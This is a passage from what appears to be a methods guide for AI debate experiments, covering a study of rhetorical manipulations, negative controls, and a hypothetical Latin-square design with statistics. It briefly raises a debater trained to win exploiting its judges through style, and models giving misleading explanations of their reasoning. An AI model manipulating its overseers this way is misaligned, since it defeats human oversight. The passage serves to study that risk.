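| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 | 0.209 |
| **All four** | **8.6 points** | **2.9 to 14.2** | **0.002** | |

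The study found evidence of an effect only for the four manipulations taken together. No single one had a significant effect, but only about 75 people saw each kind, so the intervals are wide. The study therefore doesn't show which kinds work or whether some work better than others (p = 0.956 for a difference).

The 8.6 points are half the difference between how often participants chose side A when it had the manipulation (66.9%) and when side B had it (49.7%). In the plain debates, they chose side A 70.8% of the time, more often than when side A was manipulated, though that may be chance because the plain group had only 72 people. The data show that side A did better when it had the manipulation than when side B had it, but not that manipulating side A helped it compared with a plain debate.

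Accuracy was about 51% with and without manipulation, because the design assigned the manipulation to the culprit's side and the innocent suspect's side equally often. Judges used a cue that didn't correlate with the truth, choosing the manipulated side 58.6% of the time. If half of them saw the manipulation on the correct side, the two figures imply that they were right about 60% of the time in that condition and about 43% of the time when it was on the false side.

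The comparison is sounder than the study's comparison of speaking orders because each manipulation appeared on both sides of every story, so differences in difficulty between stories can't produce the shift. Four stories are still a small sample for generalizing about debates.

### What the screening limits

Every manipulated debate that people saw had already swayed at least one model judge. Liu and colleagues had six language models judge the plain and manipulated versions of each debate. They kept a manipulated version only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it, and they regenerated the rest.

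The 8.6 points come from speeches selected for their effect, so an average speech full of jargon may have a smaller one. Selecting speeches this way is useful for testing whether a debater trained to win could exploit its judges, because training also reinforces whatever wins, but it is a poor way to estimate how much ordinary differences in style distort a debate experiment.

Selecting speeches for persuasiveness may also have changed more than their rhetoric. Among several versions of a jargon-filled speech, the one that sways a model may happen to explain the evidence better. The plain speeches did not go through this selection, so it could account for part of the shift. To measure that part, researchers could generate new plain versions of one side's speeches and screen them the same way.

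For the same reason, the models' verdicts aren't independent evidence that the manipulations work. In one debate about a stolen trophy, jargon on the innocent suspect's side led all six models to accuse him, although five had chosen the culprit in the plain debate. The screening ensured that every manipulated debate had some such result.

Two other features limit what the study shows about debate. The verbosity manipulation added a second reason with its own facts, so its 11-point shift, the largest of the four, may partly reflect a better case. The opponent's speeches also stayed the same, so no opponent pointed out a straw man or asked what a piece of jargon meant. Debate is supposed to protect the judge by allowing such challenges, but the experiment shows how people react to manipulation when no one challenges it.

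### From a shift to an effect on accuracy

An intervention measures how strongly a cue sways the judge, and the cue-only baseline measures how often it is on the correct side. Together they give a rough estimate of the inflation. The calculation is the same as for a position preference, with the cue in place of first position. If the cue is on one side of every debate, moves the verdict towards that side by Δ points and is on the correct side in a share *c* of the debates, it changes accuracy by

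(2*c* − 1) × Δ.

If a cue is as strong as the average manipulation here (Δ = 8.6) and is on the correct side 58% of the time, it would raise accuracy by 1.4 points. At 80%, it would raise accuracy by 5.2 points. The formula assumes that the cue sways the judge equally in easy and hard debates. If it works mainly in close debates, and those are also where it tends to be on the correct side, the inflation will be larger.

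Testing each cue costs less with a model judge than with people. The experimenter shows the judge three versions of each debate: one without the cue, one with the cue on one side, and one with it on the other. The experimenter can then compare the judge's decisions across versions of the same debate. Someone who doesn't know which answer is correct should first check that all three versions make the same claims.

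### Debates with nothing to find

A *negative control* is a test in which the judge has no legitimate way to beat a known score. A higher score means something other than the arguments is revealing the answer.

One such control gives both speakers the same text and quotations, and changes only the name of the answer. The judge must pick a side, because it would probably declare a tie if allowed to. Its accuracy should then match that of the naive judge. If the naive judge scores 50% and this judge scores 60% on the same questions over 200 debates (95% interval 53% to 67%), the experimenter should check whether the labels, order or formatting reveal the correct answer.

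In another control, both answers are false. Each QuALITY question has four answers, only one of them correct, so the experimenter can choose two wrong ones. The experimenter tosses a coin to decide which to mark as "correct", then runs the debate with the usual prompts, filters and software. The judge should pick the marked answer about half the time. Accuracy clearly above 50% would mean that the procedure treats the marked side differently, perhaps by filtering its drafts less strictly.

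When both answers in a debate are false, a judge who is 90% confident in one of them has been persuaded by something other than the truth, although that answer may have more apparent support in the story. If the side with more quotations keeps winning, the experimenter can test whether quotations sway the judge by varying the number each side uses.

Neither control can rule out a stylistic cue that reveals the truthful side. Identical arguments have no differences in style, and when both answers are false, a habit that appears only in false arguments will appear on both sides. A clean result therefore shows only that the procedure doesn't reveal the answer. The classifier and the interventions are still needed to check the speeches for cues.

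### Asking judges for their reasons

Asking judges why they chose an answer would be easier, but they can report only the cues they notice. When Liu and colleagues showed participants a definition of bias in argument after their verdicts and asked whether they had noticed any, participants rarely said they had.

| | Manipulated debates (297 people) | Plain debates (72 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed some bias | 55% | 49% |
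| Identified the manipulated side | 30% | – |
| Identified the kind of manipulation | 11% | – |

Participants reported bias almost as often when the researchers had added none as when they had added some. Verbosity was the easiest kind to recognise, but only 21% named it correctly. Participants who were familiar with the kind of manipulation they saw chose the manipulated side as often as those who were not.

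The 88 people who identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%, p = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the bias may have led them to discount the argument. But participants answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more inclined to call it biased. That tendency would produce the same gap even if nobody had noticed any bias while reading.

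Participants could also explain their verdicts in their own words, and the researchers analysed 242 of these explanations. Most cited evidence from the case, such as who had the opportunity to commit the crime, but this doesn't show that the evidence decided the verdict. Among participants whose explanations relied mainly on physical evidence in a manipulated debate, 31 of 45 (69%) chose the manipulated side, compared with 62% of everyone who gave an explanation for such a debate. A speaker's style can affect which evidence seems decisive, and the judge will then sincerely cite that evidence.

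Experimenters should ask judges for their reasons before giving any feedback, because a judge who has just learned that the losing speaker was honest will look back on the debate differently. Michael and colleagues told judges whether their answer was right, then asked them to explain why they had got it right or wrong. Model judges can explain their decisions on request, but Michael and colleagues note that language models, too, can give misleading explanations of their reasoning.

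The reasons judges give for their verdicts are more useful for suggesting cues than for ruling them out. One participant in the detective study wrote that the accusation was "much more direct in Side B". If several comments mention directness, an experimenter can add it to the classifier's list of cues, then make one side's accusation more direct and see whether the verdicts change.

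## A worked study design with numbers

The experiment in this section is hypothetical, and its results are invented. It measures how often a judge picks the correct answer after a debate about a hidden story. There are 240 questions, each about a different story and each with one correct answer and one plausible false answer. Two debater models, X and Y, debate every question twice. X defends the correct answer in one debate and Y defends it in the other, which makes 480 debates. The judge evaluates each debate twice, once with the correct side first and once with it second, for a total of 960 judgments.

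### Four versions of every question

Each question has four versions, or cells.

| Cell | Defends the correct answer | Correct side's place | Verdicts from a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | First | 240 |
| B | X | Second | 240 |
| C | Y | First | 240 |
| D | Y | Second | 240 |

Cells A and B contain the same speeches in opposite orders, and so do C and D. The debaters write simultaneously, so reversing the order doesn't put a reply before the speech it answers. The four cells together balance speech order and the assignment of sides.

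A model judge can decide all four cells of every question, each in a fresh context. The experimenter also needs 240 repeat verdicts, one on a randomly chosen cell of each question, to measure random inconsistency, and leaves these out of the accuracy figure. The naive baseline, in which the judge has no transcript, adds 480 verdicts because the judge should also see the answers in both orders.

### Sharing the questions among human judges

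Each judge should see each question only once, partly because they might remember it. *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm*, a guide to methods in language research, adds that participants can work out the pattern when an item returns in a different condition. A judge who noticed that every debate came back with the sides reversed could start giving consistent verdicts on purpose.

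The experimenter therefore divides the judges into four groups and the questions into four sets of 60, then assigns the cells with a *Latin square*, a square grid in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | A | B | C | D |
| **Group 2** | B | C | D | A |
| **Group 3** | C | D | A | B |
| **Group 4** | D | A | B | C |

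Each set of questions (a column) appears in all four cells, and each group of judges (a row) gets all four. An easy set or a skilled group therefore raises accuracy equally in every cell.

Each group has to judge all 240 questions, which is too many for one person. With five judges in each group, each judge takes 48 questions, 12 from each set, for a total of 20 judges and 960 judgments. The main human test by Khan and colleagues was about the same size, with 21 judges who each received 47 questions and gave 953 judgments in total. Khan and colleagues also used Latin squares to decide which protocol each judge would use for each question, but they generated a new transcript for every judgment. The judges in this design have to share transcripts, because comparing the two orders requires showing the same debate in both. They also can't question the debaters, since their questions would change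 the debate.

The experimenter assigns judges to groups and questions to sets at random, then shuffles each judge's reading order. Without the shuffle, a judge in Group 1 would begin with 12 debates in a row that all had the correct side first. *Synergistic effects of action observation and object affordance on cortical excitability*, a protocol for a stroke study, uses a Latin square with the same rows, but to balance the order in which participants meet four conditions. If the sequence of conditions matters, a Williams design is stronger. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, a study of sentence ratings, describes it as a Latin square in which each condition follows each of the others equally often.

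In the square, every judge gets the correct side first in exactly 24 of 48 debates, so a judge who knew this might try to even out their verdicts. Khan and colleagues avoided an exact split of consultants for the same reason. The experimenter can instead randomly assign the four cells to the four judges who share a question, separately for each question. Every question still appears in all four cells, but the number of debates with the correct side first now varies between judges, typically by three or four above or below 24.

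### How precise the results would be

Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time. If all the judgments were independent, the 95% interval on the difference between the two orders, with 480 judgments in each, would extend

1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 480) = 5.5 percentage points

either side of the estimate. *Power* is the chance that an experiment will find a real difference statistically significant. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or about 7.8 points. Smaller gaps could easily go unnoticed.

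However, the four judgments on one question aren't independent. If the false answer is unusually tempting, the judge may get all four wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen set. The interval then describes accuracy on that larger set, and judging one question four times gives less information about it than judging four questions once each.

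Miller's correction adds the covariance between every pair of scores in the same group, or *cluster*, to the usual variance. When every cluster has *m* judgments with a correlation of ρ, this multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

At 75% accuracy, a correlation of 0.2 means the judge is right on a second version of a question 80% of the time after getting the first right, and 60% of the time after getting it wrong. The multiplier is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so 960 judgments carry as much information about overall accuracy as 960 ÷ 1.6 = 600 independent ones. The 95% interval widens from ±2.7 to ±3.5 points.

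The same correlation makes the comparison between orders *more* precise. Each question appears twice in each order, so subtracting one order's score from the other's cancels out the question's difficulty. If the correlations between all four cells are equal, the variance of the gap is 1 − ρ times what it would be with uncorrelated cells.

| Correlation within a question | Equivalent independent judgments | Interval for accuracy | Interval for the gap between orders | Gap detected with 80% power |
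|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960 | ±2.7 | ±5.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 600 | ±3.5 | ±4.9 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 384 | ±4.3 | ±3.9 | 5.5 |

In practice, two verdicts on the same debate will probably agree more often than verdicts on different debates about the same question. If the correlation is 0.4 for verdicts on the same debate and 0.1 for verdicts on different debates about the same question, the average is still 0.2 and the interval for accuracy is unchanged. But the interval for the gap between orders narrows to ±4.2 points, and the interval for the gap between debaters widens to ±6.0 points.

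Adding questions helps more than repeating judgments on the same questions. Judging every cell twice would give 1,920 judgments, equivalent to at most 800 independent ones, and probably fewer because repeats of the same cell tend to agree. Doubling the number of questions would give the same total, but equivalent to 1,200 independent judgments. Lowering a model judge's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much its replies vary, isn't a good alternative. Miller warns that this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions.

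The correction can be much larger than in this example. Miller found that accounting for clustering multiplied standard errors by 1.10 on RACE-H and 3.05 on DROP, two reading tests with several questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. In the hypothetical experiment, ignoring the clusters would make its standard errors 21% too small.

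Correlation between judgments reduces precision most when the judgments come from only a few clusters. Liu and colleagues had 369 judgments on four detective stories, or about 92 per story. Even a correlation of 0.05 within a story would make these equivalent to about 66 independent judgments for measuring accuracy. The same reduction would apply to their comparison of speaking orders, since order varied only between stories.

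Human judgments also cluster by judge. If the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 6 points, two judgments by the same person have a correlation of about 0.02. With 48 judgments each, the multiplier becomes 1 + 3 × 0.2 + 47 × 0.02 = 2.54, and the interval for accuracy widens to ±4.4 points. Recruiting 40 judges to make 24 judgments each would narrow it to ±3.9. The comparison between orders becomes less precise if judges differ in how strongly they favour the first position, but not if they differ only in skill, because each judge sees both orders about equally often.

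A mixed-effects regression can handle both kinds of cluster by estimating how much questions and judges vary. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this regression may assume the same variation within every cluster, whereas Miller's formula works directly from the data. A large difference between the two methods' results suggests that some clusters are much more uniform than others.

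### Reading the four cells

Suppose the model judge is right in 80% of debates in cell A, 72% in B, 78% in C and 70% in D, and that the correlation between any two cells is 0.2.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (80 + 72 + 78 + 70) ÷ 4 | 75% | 71.5% to 78.5% |
| Gap between orders | (80 + 78) ÷ 2 − (72 + 70) ÷ 2 | 8 points | 3.1 to 12.9 |
| Gap between debaters | (80 + 72) ÷ 2 − (78 + 70) ÷ 2 | 2 points | −2.9 to 6.9 |

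The judge favours the first position. There is no clear evidence that it favours either debater, but the interval includes a gap of nearly 7 points.

### Decisions to make before collecting data

The primary measure is accuracy averaged over the four cells. Each question scores 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the 240 scores divided by √240. The experimenter can also get a confidence interval by drawing 240 questions at random with replacement, thousands of times, and recalculating accuracy each time. The four verdicts on a question must stay together in each draw.

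If the judge's verdict changes with the order, that debate contributes one right and one wrong verdict. The experimenter keeps both and applies the same rule to the naive baseline. If a model judge names no answer, the experimenter asks once more and scores the verdict as ½ if the judge still names none.

The gaps between orders and between debaters are secondary measures. Testing both raises the chance of a false positive, so the experimenter applies Holm's correction. With two tests, this doubles the smaller p-value and, if the larger one is below that result, raises it to match. Uncorrected values of 0.03 and 0.04 both become 0.06. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can apply this correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might leave out of the paper.

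An experimenter who wants to report that order made no difference must also decide in advance the largest gap that counts as negligible. A non-significant result isn't enough, because the confidence interval may still include a large gap. If the limit is 8 points, the whole 90% interval, which here extends 4.1 points either side of the estimate, must lie between −8 and +8. If order had no effect, this experiment would meet that standard about 88% of the time.

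Rules for excluding judges need exact thresholds. Before their study, Liu and colleagues preregistered a plan to exclude people who failed a comprehension or attention check, but they did not describe either check. In the study, people had to pass the comprehension check before they could start, and most later exclusions were for reading faster than 400 words per minute. The researchers disclosed these changes, and the speed limit comes from published research on reading. But because the plan did not mention the limit, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results.

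Exclusions can also upset the balance between orders. Liu and colleagues planned 200 judgments with the correct side first and 200 with it second, and ended up with 179 and 190. In the hypothetical study, a new judge replaces each excluded judge and receives the same questions in the same cells. The experimenter also reports accuracy with the excluded judges included. The primary measure includes debates in which a speaker concedes, and a second figure omits them.

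Finally, the experimenter must decide how accurate a cue-only classifier can be before the speeches need rewriting. The classifier can run before any judge reads a debate. A reasonable threshold is 55% accuracy on stories outside the training data. If the two debates on each question have a correlation of 0.1, a classifier with no useful cues would reach 55% by chance only about 2% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 58% would reach it about 90% of the time. A cue that is right 55% of the time and moves verdicts by 20 points would inflate judge accuracy by 2 points, so anything below the threshold should do little harm.

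If the classifier reaches the threshold, a separate model rewrites every speech on both sides, and the experimenter runs the classifier again. The plan should allow only one rewrite, because an experimenter who keeps rewriting until the score drops below 55% may succeed by luck. If the second score is still too high, the study can go ahead, but the paper must report the leak next to the accuracy.

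### Auditing a published paper

An outside reader can check a paper against the same list. For example, a reader can use the inventory of debates that Liu and colleagues published to check how they balanced speaking order.

The middle column shows what the hypothetical study with a model judge might report.

| Item to look for | Hypothetical study | Conclusion that is unsafe without it |
|---|---|---|
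| Accuracy and number of judgments for each order | 79% with the correct side first, 71% second; 480 each | A preference for one position did not inflate accuracy |
| Whether both orders occurred within every question | Yes | Order caused the gap between the two accuracies |
| Scoring of debates where the verdict changed with the order | One right, one wrong | Accuracy is comparable with the naive baseline or another study |
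| Accuracy with each debater on the correct side | 76% with X, 74% with Y; 480 each | The judge followed the truth, not a favourite debater |
| In consultancy, the base rate and the accuracy on correct and false answers | No consultancy | The judge can tell a correct consultant from a wrong one |
| Naive accuracy on the same questions | 50%, both orders | Reading the debate helped the judge |
| Numbers of questions, stories and judges | 240 questions, 240 stories, one model | The result applies to other questions or other judges |
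| Method for the standard error | From 240 question scores | A reported difference is larger than chance would explain |
| Cue-only accuracy on unseen stories | 52%; threshold 55% | Style did not reveal the correct side |
| Concessions and rejected drafts for each side | Concessions: 2% false side, 0% correct side | Accuracy would survive a more determined liar |
| Feedback given to the judge | None | The judge did not learn the cues from the correct answers |
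| Exclusion rules, and the result with nobody excluded | No exclusions | The result does not depend on whom the researchers removed |
| Primary measure and number of planned comparisons | Accuracy over four cells; two other comparisons | The highlighted result is not the luckiest of many |
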